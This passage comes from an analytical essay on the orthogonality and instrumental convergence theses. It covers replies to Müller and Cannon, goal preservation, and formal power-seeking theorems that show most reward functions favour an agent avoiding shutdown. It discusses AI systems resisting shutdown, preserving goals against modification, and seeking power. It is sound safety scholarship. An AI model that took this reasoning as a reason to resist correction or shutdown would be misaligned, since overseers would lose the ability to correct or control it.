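- So would killing all humans.

Ten others are supposedly inaccessible to the system. Some are about conduct: winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery, the system is responsible for its actions, and keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Others are about harm: world domination may bring suffering and violate rights, killing everyone has negative utility, and stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided. The rest compare goals: some things matter more than winning at Go, some goals are better than others,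 consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and more overall utility is better than less.

Müller and Cannon doubt that any notion of intelligence is general enough to include the four dangerous thoughts and narrow enough to exclude the other ten. But they suggest that notions of intelligence may form a continuum, and leave open the possibility that engineers could find a technical "middle way".

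### Why a capable system might keep its goal

Olle Häggström, a mathematician and one of Miller's coauthors, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He works through the four explanations that Müller and Cannon reject.

He agrees with them about two. A superintelligence that could not reflect on its goals would not fit the definition, since reflecting on goals is something people can do. And he thinks a system that revised its goals without acting on the new ones makes no sense, because in AI research a system's goal is what it acts to achieve.

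Häggström is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is part of being intelligent. People seem to find it useful to consider their lives as a whole, and they do so more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more. Häggström regards this inference as wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on how engineers design the system.

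His main argument concerns the remaining explanation, that a system might reflect on its final goal without revising it. Imagine an AI that wants to maximize paperclips and begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To settle the question it needs a standard, and the only one it has is paperclips. In the notation above, if $u$ values paperclips and $v$ values ecosystems, it will keep its goal whenever

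$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{its future self pursues } u] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{its future self pursues } v].$$

The old goal $u$ appears on both sides because the system chooses before its goal has changed. If it wants paperclips now, a future self that still wanted them would normally make more than one that didn't, so the system keeps its goal. This is the reasoning behind goal preservation, which Bostrom and Omohundro include among the convergent instrumental goals.

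The inequality can fail when other agents react to the system's goals, as in the cases Miller and colleagues describe. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that can read a paperclip maximizer's source code orders it to care about ecosystems. The more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the maximizer obeys. The maximizer changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

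The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a system that switched for this reason had never been a pure paperclip maximizer. Its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard, and then to pursue that.

This answer protects the argument, but if every system that revises its final goal is taken to have had a different final goal all along, then goal preservation is close to true by definition. It predicts what a real system will do only if someone can tell what the system's final goal is before it faces the choice.

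### Considering a claim and accepting it

Häggström's response to the AlphaGo+++ list depends on an ambiguity in the word "accessible". He distinguishes weak accessibility, where a system can consider whether a claim is true, from strong accessibility, where it can also conclude that the claim is true.

In the weak sense, all fourteen thoughts are accessible, because people can consider them and so a superintelligence can too. In the strong sense, greater intelligence can make a false claim less accessible. For example, a more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, an agent that cares only about Go and reasons well will correctly reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility when its number of wins stays the same.

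The objection depends on what "utility" and "better" mean. Häggström considers replacing them with a measure independent of the agent's goal, such as the number of violations of the Ten Commandments or the balance of pleasure over suffering. The Go player could then agree that killing everyone would make things worse by that measure, but it would have no reason to care about the measure.

The philosopher Leonard Dung answers Müller and Cannon with the usual reply to Mitchell, that knowing a value differs from holding it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals, but thinks it may lack a reason to change them. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants their team to win. Judged by that goal, changing it would be a bad idea, because the footballer might then join the opposing side.

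The distinction is easy to overlook. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from an AI system's intelligence. This finding makes the intuition behind Müller and Cannon's objection weak evidence by itself, though it doesn't show that the inference is wrong.

A different argument would connect intelligence to motive directly. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. Dung replies that this concerns moral ability, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. The reply seems too quick, because responding appropriately to someone's pain usually involves caring about it as well as noticing it. But Railton's evidence comes from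 people, who learn about the world and one another's feelings at the same time, and machines may not learn that way.

### Whether a wider view of the means calls the end into question

In Müller and Cannon's own examples, an agent that takes a wider view gives up one goal for the sake of another that it already has. A general loses a battle because she wants to win the war, and she doesn't need to ask whether the war is worth winning. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because they are playing to enjoy themselves, but the adult cared about the child before the game began.

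An agent with a wide view will also see that its own goals could change, since others might try to change them, so it can compare the consequences of having different goals. But the comparison needs a standard, and looking at more of the world doesn't supply a new one. In the expected-utility formula, a wider view adds more options for $a$ and more outcomes to the sum, but it doesn't change $u$.

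The AlphaGo+++ list also obscures the difference between facts and values. The claim that world domination may cause suffering is partly a prediction, and an agent planning to dominate the world would need it to foresee who would resist. An agent that cares only about Go might well agree that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, because inconsistent goals waste effort, but it would disagree that some things matter more than Go. The agent's choice of which claims to accept is therefore not arbitrary, because it depends on whether they bear on winning.

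When the paper was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, with a request for criticism, one reader tried to show how the AlphaGo+++ list would look to a single-minded agent. Suppose you knew that everyone else was in a secret prison, that you were in a simulation whose other inhabitants felt nothing, and that everyone real would be tortured forever unless white won a certain game of Go. You would bribe the opponent, protect yourself and gather influence, and you would not worry about the rights of simulated people. You would still be just as able to think about ethics. The example relies on ordinary human concern for others to motivate the behavior, so it doesn't show that a mind could care about Go for its own sake, but it does show that single-mindedness need not come from a gap in understanding.

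Müller, commenting as VCM, maintained that purely instrumental intelligence would be "very limited", and that the generality needed for existential risk would exclude orthogonality. A reader pointed out that the thesis doesn't prevent agents from considering any proposition, and the remaining disagreement was over whether considering a moral claim can motivate an agent that doesn't already care. Müller acknowledged that the paper has "no theory of goals" and wondered whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge anything at all. This comes close to Häggström's premise, because if judging goals requires a fixed one, a system with only one final goal cannot reason its way out of that goal.

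Another reader objected to the paper's singularity claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, since most people who worry about AI think only that it could. Müller called the point important and agreed that the argument may not need the stronger claim, in which case it would take a different form. Carlsmith's argument already has that form, since he assigns a probability to each step.

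A wide view could still affect the agent's goal indirectly. AlphaGo's goal was clear because the rules defined the result of every game. An agent that can bribe, threaten or kill its opponent has to decide whether a game won that way counts as a win. If its designers wrote down a precise $u$, the answer is already fixed. But if the agent acquired its goal from ordinary games, its past may not settle the question. Widening its view then forces it to decide what its goal is, even if it never asks whether the goal is worth having.

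### If there are objective moral truths

Häggström concedes that his reply might fail if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. For that to happen, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is skeptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

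If the Tall Order holds, the paperclip maximizer would probably give up paperclips. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors was partly circular, because he assumed that such a stable final goal is possible, which the Tall Order rules out. He replies that giving the Tall Order some chance of being true lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe, but not to zero. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 percent.

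The link between knowing and acting is the most doubtful part of the Tall Order. It depends on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. Dung reports survey figures from 2020 in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism and about 41 percent toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, roughly 27 percent would hold both ($0.65 \times 0.41$), and Dung expects the true share to be lower because realists tend to reject internalism. These figures measure opinion, not the probability that the views are true, but they show that the Tall Order is a minority view even among specialists.

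Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't be reassuring even if it were true. A professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept this, but they say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because the professor doesn't fully grasp the words. They would say the same of a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

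The reply works against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. It doesn't fully answer someone who thinks that grasping what is bad about suffering changes what an agent wants. That is a claim about how minds work, which the survey figures and the definitions of moral words can't settle.

Müller asked on LessWrong whether a moral realist can accept the orthogonality thesis. A realist who rejects internalism can, by holding that the paperclip maximizer either is wrong about what matters or knows what matters, and keeps making paperclips in both cases. Müller and Cannon had suggested that defenders might need relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, and that a relativist could only call human extinction bad "in my ethics". Häggström considers this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day. The argument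 for catastrophic risk needs neither relativism nor realism, because it concerns what will move a system to act.

Müller and Cannon also consider the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation. They ask whether it is possible, whether an AI without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. The last two questions are irrelevant, because a system with no moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon also say that anyone who adopts this repair no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But defenders of the thesis have in mind exactly this kind of system, one that understands morality and pursues something else.

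An AI that acted on moral truth might not be good for people in any case. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent would align itself with objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Those values may not favor the designers. Müller and Cannon grant that some arguments support human extinction as the best outcome, though they don't endorse that conclusion. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry that if pleasure were the only good, a moral superintelligence might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for people.

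*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that realists disagree radically about which moral claims are true, and that realism doesn't provide a way to infer the right values from data about human behavior. If realism is true, developers trying to build safe systems have to estimate the values instead of specifying them, and nobody has shown that estimating them is easier.

### Systems whose goals are learned and inconsistent

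The argument for goal preservation is straightforward when an agent judges every proposed change by one fixed goal. Häggström doubts that people work this way. He thinks our flexibility reflects confusion about what we want, and that a single-minded AI would resemble a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But current AI systems acquire their motives from human writing and many kinds of training, and those motives may be as confused as ours.

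Suppose a system wants to finish its tasks quickly and also to protect users' privacy. It is considering whether to remove its concern for privacy, which would improve speed by 10 units and worsen privacy by 10. When it is working on code, it gives speed a weight of 0.8 and privacy 0.2, so the change scores $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ and the system accepts it. When it is discussing ethics, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the change scores $-4$ and the system rejects it. The decision depends on what the system is doing when the question comes up, so no single $u$ determines it.

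Häggström's argument doesn't imply that such a system will keep its original goals. But it doesn't follow that the goals will improve, as Müller and Cannon's objection requires. When LessWrong readers pressed this point, VCM said only that the results of reflection would not be random, but they could be orderly and still be bad. The system in the example might lose its concern for privacy during an afternoon of coding and have no reason to restore it afterward. A reader also noted that an agent might reflect too late, concluding that Go doesn't matter long after it had destroyed all life for the sake of the game.

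Defenders of orthogonality need to explain why people revise their goals if machines wouldn't. Dung offers two possible explanations. Our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we don't revise. Or people and AI systems may differ, because the reward function that engineers choose for an AI system is independent of its ability to reason. Hunger strikers fit the first explanation only in part, since they still want food but let something else outweigh it. The second fits systems that learn by trial and error to maximize a score, such as game-playing programs that learn to collect points by going in circles. Dung leaves open whether varied reward functions could also produce a system that handles a wide range of real-world tasks, and whether the reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways.

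Language models are the obvious test, and their moral understanding is already much better than AlphaGo+++'s. When Thorstad gave a current model the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it replied that the goal should not be pursued at all costs and mentioned competing aims such as saving lives and preventing suffering. So a system trained on human writing, unlike Häggström's paperclip maximizer, has standards by which it could question a crude goal. However, Thorstad's test doesn't show that the model would act on those standards when they conflicted with what it had learned to do in training.

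In the 54 runs of *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote the prompts that guided them, and the researchers classified the values in each run's first and last versions. Three values appeared across all the models. Others depended on the model, such as acknowledging uncertainty, which was common in Claude models and GPT-5.1 but appeared in only one run each for GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini. Gemini kept adopting new personas and had no settled set of values. This is weak evidence about final goals, because a prompt is easier to change than what a model learned in training, and the shared values may come from similar training. But the runs fit neither the view that a system will defend a fixed goal nor the view that all capable systems will agree on a common morality.

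Häggström describes a possibility of this kind, which he credits to Armstrong. A system's goals may change over time and eventually settle. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one set of goals if the Tall Order is right. There could also be a moderate number of sets on which they could settle, and developers would then have to find out which are good and make sure that a system starts close enough to one of them to end up there. This third possibility seems the most plausible for systems with learned and inconsistent goals, although nobody has yet mapped where such goals would settle.

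*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, argues that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, so some values will shift as a system's understanding improves. It then argues that they shift in a particular direction and that drives such as self-preservation are more than tools for reaching arbitrary ends. If that were true, orthogonality would be false but the danger would remain, because reflection would lead systems toward survival and resources instead of kindness.

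As Blackman summarizes their view in *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen agree with Müller and Cannon that a general intelligence could question its values. They conclude that alignment is impossible, because such a system would be free to reject the values people gave it. That conclusion is too strong, because a system that is free to reject a value may still keep it, as most people keep much of what they learned as children. But the ability that might lead a system to give up a bad goal could also lead it to give up a good one.

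Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* describes one way this could happen. Evolutionary debunking arguments say that natural selection gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true, and that we should therefore trust them less. Philosophers who read these arguments mostly go on living as before, but an AI system that took them seriously might revise its values drastically. Dale and Saad argue that a system vulnerable to these arguments is probably vulnerable to other causes of misalignment as well. Developers could test for this vulnerability before deployment by presenting a system with such arguments and checking whether its behavior changes, not just its opinions.

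## What the power-seeking theorems assume about an agent

Bostrom and Omohundro argued informally for the instrumental convergence thesis, and other researchers have since proved mathematical versions of it. A theorem must state its assumptions, so these results offer a direct way to check whether power-seeking presupposes general intelligence.

### Power in a Markov decision process

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They concern agents in a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there.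 A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so at 0.9 a reward one step away is worth 90 percent of the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

Imagine a robot at the front door of a house. It can shut itself down for good, or it can enter the hallway and go from there to the kitchen, the study or the attic, where it will stay. Intuitively, the robot has more power in the hallway than in the shutdown state, because it can still choose among three rooms.

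Turner and colleagues turn this intuition into a formula. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how much reward an agent could collect from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward an agent starting in state $s$ could collect under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of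 three such numbers.

The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If nearly all of them gave the highest reward to shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose the robot's rewards are 10 for shutdown, 5 for the kitchen, 3 for the study and 0 for the attic, and that the robot is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Its best choice is to shut down. If the rewards for shutdown and the kitchen are swapped, the kitchen becomes the best choice, and similar swaps make the study or the attic best. Every reward function that favors shutdown has three such variants that favor staying on.

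By the general theorem, one state has at least as much power as another, under most permutations, if the futures available from it include a relabeled copy of the futures available from the other. The hallway qualifies because staying in the kitchen forever is a relabeled copy of staying shut down forever, and the hallway also leads to two more rooms. By a companion result, if an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, most permutations make it optimal to avoid any particular state that it could never leave, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying to a nearby ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's own scoring.

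Most permutations make it optimal for the robot to avoid shutdown because shutdown is one destination and staying on leads to several. This isn't specific to shutdown, since most permutations also make it optimal for the robot not to end up in the attic.

It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with power 2/3. With random rewards, going north is optimal only one-third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

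### Where intelligence enters

The formula has no term for intelligence, generality or learning. Turner and colleagues instead propose optimal policies as a reasonable formal counterpart of "highly intelligent agents". An optimal agent chooses as if it knew every state and every consequence of every action and had unlimited time to compare plans.

This is a very strong assumption, but it only requires perfect performance in one environment, which can be tiny. In the robot's house, a table with two entries, one for the door and one for the hallway, is a complete optimal policy, even though it covers nothing outside the house. It makes no difference whether the robot learned the entries in two attempts or two billion, or whether a programmer typed them in.

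The theorems also leave out reflection on goals, since the reward function stays fixed. A robot that revised its goals would move from one ordering of the end states to another, and most of those orderings favor staying on. Reflection would make shutdown more likely only if it tended to produce goals that favor shutdown, as Müller and Cannon might hope.

Turner and colleagues say that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They note that many real tasks hide part of the relevant state from the agent and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal.

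### Agents that choose imperfectly

Later work shows that much weaker assumptions are enough. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the power-seeking result to policies that fall slightly short of optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality assumption altogether and requires only that an agent be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choice from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads an agent to shut down has $n$ variants of its own that lead it to stay on, then at least $n/(n+1)$ of the settings favor staying on or are neutral.

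Many ways of choosing satisfy this condition. An agent might pick at random among options that are good enough, sample a few options and take the best, or favor better options without always choosing them. Even an agent that seeks the worst outcome satisfies it, but one that ignores its settings and always makes the same choice may not.

In the robot's house, how well the robot chooses has little effect on how often it avoids shutdown. There are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways to rank the four end states from best to worst. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them, so if all the rankings are equally likely, an optimal robot avoids shutdown in 75 percent of cases. A robot that picks at random between its two best options also avoids shutdown in 75 percent of cases, because shutdown is among the top two in 12 rankings and the robot picks it half the time. The table shows how often robots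 with different ways of choosing avoid shutdown.

| How the robot chooses | How often it avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| Takes the best of the four end states | 75% |
| Picks at random between its two best | 75% |
| Takes the worst of the four | 75% |
| Picks at random among all four | 75% |
| Takes the best, but knows only of shutdown, the kitchen and the study | 67% |
| Takes the best, but knows only of shutdown and the kitchen | 50% |
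| Always shuts down | 0% |

What changes the figure is the number of alternatives that the robot represents. If it knows of $m$ alternatives to shutdown, then each of the $m+1$ end states is equally likely to be its favorite, so it avoids shutdown in a share of cases equal to

$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

The share is 90 percent with nine alternatives to shutdown and 99 percent with ninety-nine. The result therefore depends on breadth, but only on breadth relevant to the choice at hand. A robot that knew a thousand facts about chess but knew of only one room to go to instead of shutting down would avoid shutdown half the time.

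The table also shows a limit of the theorem, because a robot that picks at random does as well as an optimal one. Choosing well matters when staying on is risky. Christian Tarsney makes this point in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observing that an agent that expects to gain from a more powerful position will run some risk to reach it. Suppose the robot values shutdown at 0.5 and its best room at 0.75, and entering the hallway carries a probability $p$ of an accident worth 0. A robot that maximizes expected reward goes in when $0.75(1-p) > 0.5$, that is, when the risk is below one-third. The random robot doesn't respond to the risk. It stays on more often than not, but it wouldn't work to get around a locked door. The argument for catastrophic risk needs systems that overcome obstacles, so it assumes competent pursuit of a goal even though the theorem's counting doesn't.

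Turner and Tadepalli also conclude that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable because they find more of the available outcomes. Their example is the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts in a room with a key and can find a sword in the rooms beyond. An algorithm that can explore those rooms will train an agent to stay for the key or leave for the sword, depending on which earns more reward. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the reward can't make it go for the sword. But retargetability doesn't depend on how quickly an agent learns. An agent that found the sword after a billion attempts would be just as retargetable as one that found it after three.

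Turner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an agent that has explored only part of its environment. The environment has five end states, but the agent knows how to reach only three. The actions that lead to the other two are hidden among an astronomically large number, so it will almost certainly never find them. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's power at the start is 1/2 when it knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 when it knows how to reach three end states, and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five. Before it finds the hidden actions, it can do better by heading for the part of the environment with fewer options, because it knows how to use more of the options there. On this account, how an agent can use its position depends on what it knows.

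### Goals that training leaves open

Training rules out many goals, so a trained agent's goal isn't a random draw from all possible goals. To account for this, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior during training would have been optimal.

In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit this training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

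Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never covered the states it can reach from there, so swapping their rewards doesn't change how well a goal fits the training. If a training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on better, because the agent can then repeatedly collect a reward that shutdown would have given it only once. With $n$ such states, the share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is again $n/(n+1)$, or 75 percent when there are three.

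The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that it cares enough about the future, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that no reward is negative. It also assumes that training picks at random from the compatible goals and that the new situation leads to none of the states seen in training, and these two assumptions are the most doubtful.

CoinRun gives a reason to doubt that an agent's goal is picked at random. The agent's mistake was systematic, since it learned to do something that had always accompanied success. Real training probably tends to produce goals that are simple or that resemble what the system already does, and such goals might make shutdown more or less likely than counting goals would indicate.

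The assumption of a completely new situation becomes less realistic as training gets broader. Thorstad argues that broadly trained systems are less likely to misunderstand their goals in new situations. One agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful, but a current language model can easily explain why that is a mistake. Breadth therefore gives an agent more alternatives to shutdown but leaves fewer of them outside its training. The second effect is limited, because being able to explain a mistake isn't the same as being motivated to avoid it, and no developer can safely let a system practice taking over the world to find out what it would do.

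### From useful power to catastrophic power

Even if the theorems applied to real systems, it isn't clear how much they would show. Thorstad divides Bostrom's thesis into "goal realization" (certain things are useful for many goals) and "goal pursuit" (many agents will pursue those things), and argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, "catastrophic goal pursuit": that many agents are likely to pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if the agents succeeded. Most people want to be paid, but almost nobody tries to rule the world, partly because they lack the opportunity and partly because most don't find the prospect appealing.

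A small flaw in a system's goals wouldn't lead to catastrophic goal pursuit. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerous. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. A system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so highly that achieving it outweighs that harm.

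The theorems prove neither, because they use "power" in a different sense. In the formula, an agent gains power by becoming better able to achieve goals, and an agent that wants to save whales can gain power this way without harming anyone. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings but would go along with any suggestion. Each of them could get any pizza, so each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. One person's power limits another's when people want different things and won't give way, but that conflict is an additional fact about the situation.

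Thorstad also objects that showing agents would avoid shutdown supports the wrong step of the argument. In Thorstad's reconstruction, it is a reply to the suggestion that people could switch off a system that was trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that a system would try to disempower people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that sufficiently patient optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others.

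I think this objection is only partly right, because the shutdown result doesn't require an agent that already wants power over people.

The theorems cover a robot whose only goal is to stay in the kitchen. A system with an ordinary goal that resists being switched off has already removed the simplest way to correct it. That is what separates power-seeking from an ordinary accident in Carlsmith's example of the electrical grid. Such resistance would still fall far short of disempowering humanity.

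### The Dreamland problem

One of Thorstad's objections uses the counting method against itself. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If the robot's house has nine Dreamland states and three rooms, there are twelve end states, and a Dreamland state comes first in 75 percent of the possible rankings. By the reasoning used to predict that the robot would avoid shutdown, it should now choose Dreamland.

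Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then developers could easily remove the danger by giving every system a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are nearly identical and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer but points out that defenders who give it abandon the counting argument, because if nine dream states count as one option, we can no longer infer what an agent will prefer from the number of states.

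The best reply is to count differences that matter to the goal instead of states. A robot that wants to make paperclips scores all nine dream states at zero because none contains paperclips, and dividing Dreamland into a thousand states wouldn't change that. The kitchen, the study and the attic might contain different amounts of wire, so they remain distinct options. Turner and Tadepalli count this way in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward depends on which items the player holds.

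This reply preserves the result for goals about the outside world, which are mostly the kind people will want systems to have. But it assumes something about what agents care about, which the original theorem was meant to avoid. It also makes breadth more important, because an agent has to represent the outside world before its goals can depend on differences there.

### Whether permuted goals reveal anything about a real agent

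Thorstad's other main objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". A robot acts on its own rewards, so its behavior isn't affected by the fact that most rearrangements of those rewards would favor something else. The permutations are relevant only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person was close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favor crime without making crime any more likely.

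The objection shows that counting can't supply the probability of a bad goal, but counting can still be used to estimate how often an agent would avoid shutdown when training fails to settle its goal. Suppose training succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, producing a robot that ranks shutdown first whenever people ask for it, and leaves the ranking to chance in the other 10 percent. The robot then avoids shutdown in $0.1 \times 0.75 = 7.5$ percent of attempts. As the number of rooms grows, this figure approaches 10 percent. Breadth determines how much of the failure rate turns into shutdown avoidance, while the failure rate itself depends on how hard alignment is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that this may be hard.

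### Random desires and particular choices

In Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, the same question gets a treatment from decision theory.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely to choose some actions than others. Gallow finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later, but no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

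The robot's house shows how this is compatible with the result about shutdown. Gallow asks whether an agent facing $n$ options is more than $1/n$ likely to choose a particular one. If the robot picks directly among four end states, each has a probability of one-quarter, and there is no bias against shutdown. If it first chooses between shutdown and the hallway, it picks the hallway 75 percent of the time, because the hallway leads to the other three end states. A robot whose only alternative was to sit forever in a locked closet would choose shutdown half the time. An agent with random goals therefore favors survival to the extent that surviving keeps other options open.

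Gallow also argues, like Thorstad, that useful things aren't always worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many ends, but pursuing it isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her mind would only delay the milk. Even having more options can be a disadvantage, since they take time to consider and may cause resentment.

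A more capable agent is more likely to succeed at a given plan, so more plans become worth trying whatever it wants. This partly supports some people's reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply makes a claim about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis says we can't assume. He is right about drawbacks such as boredom or guilt, but the risk of failure depends on ability as well as desire. An agent could have that ability without being able to learn quickly or reconsider its goals.

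Tarsney defends a more general version of the thesis while accepting some of these limits. Tarsney replaces the Markov decision process with a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent among all outcomes, but nobody knows which ones it prefers. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of the same utilities. A position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

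In the simplest case, one position offers every option that another does, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more options. If the extra options let the agent improve its prospects in every direction, as money might, it will choose that position with probability 1. This covers survival, under some idealization, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. It also covers free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

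Real choices usually close some options while opening others, and then a ranking of positions by power can fail. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, expects a value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The choice depends on the agent's goals, so no ranking by power can predict it in every case.

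The prediction is stronger when an agent has a chance at absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility can do no better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a world where many strong rivals keep one another in check, seeking power is risky and means giving up other opportunities, so the thesis may predict little. By this reasoning, the incentive is strongest for systems whose abilities would let them take control. How general those abilities must be is a separate question from whether the systems would want control.

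Tarsney also allows that an agent might dislike seeking power. If nobody knows anything about its goals, it is as likely to be drawn to power as to dislike seeking it, so agents may still tend to seek power overall. Developers do know something, however, because they can try to train systems to dislike seeking power. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

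### An incentive that doesn't depend on random goals

A different reply doesn't rely on random goals. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the incentive to avoid shutdown follows from the goal itself. A system that needs a year to count the sand on a beach will fall short if someone switches it off after a week. The same is true of any goal that takes time and doesn't itself require people to stay in control, however training produced it. Sia's errand is another example, since she won't deliver the milk if someone shuts her down on the way to the store.

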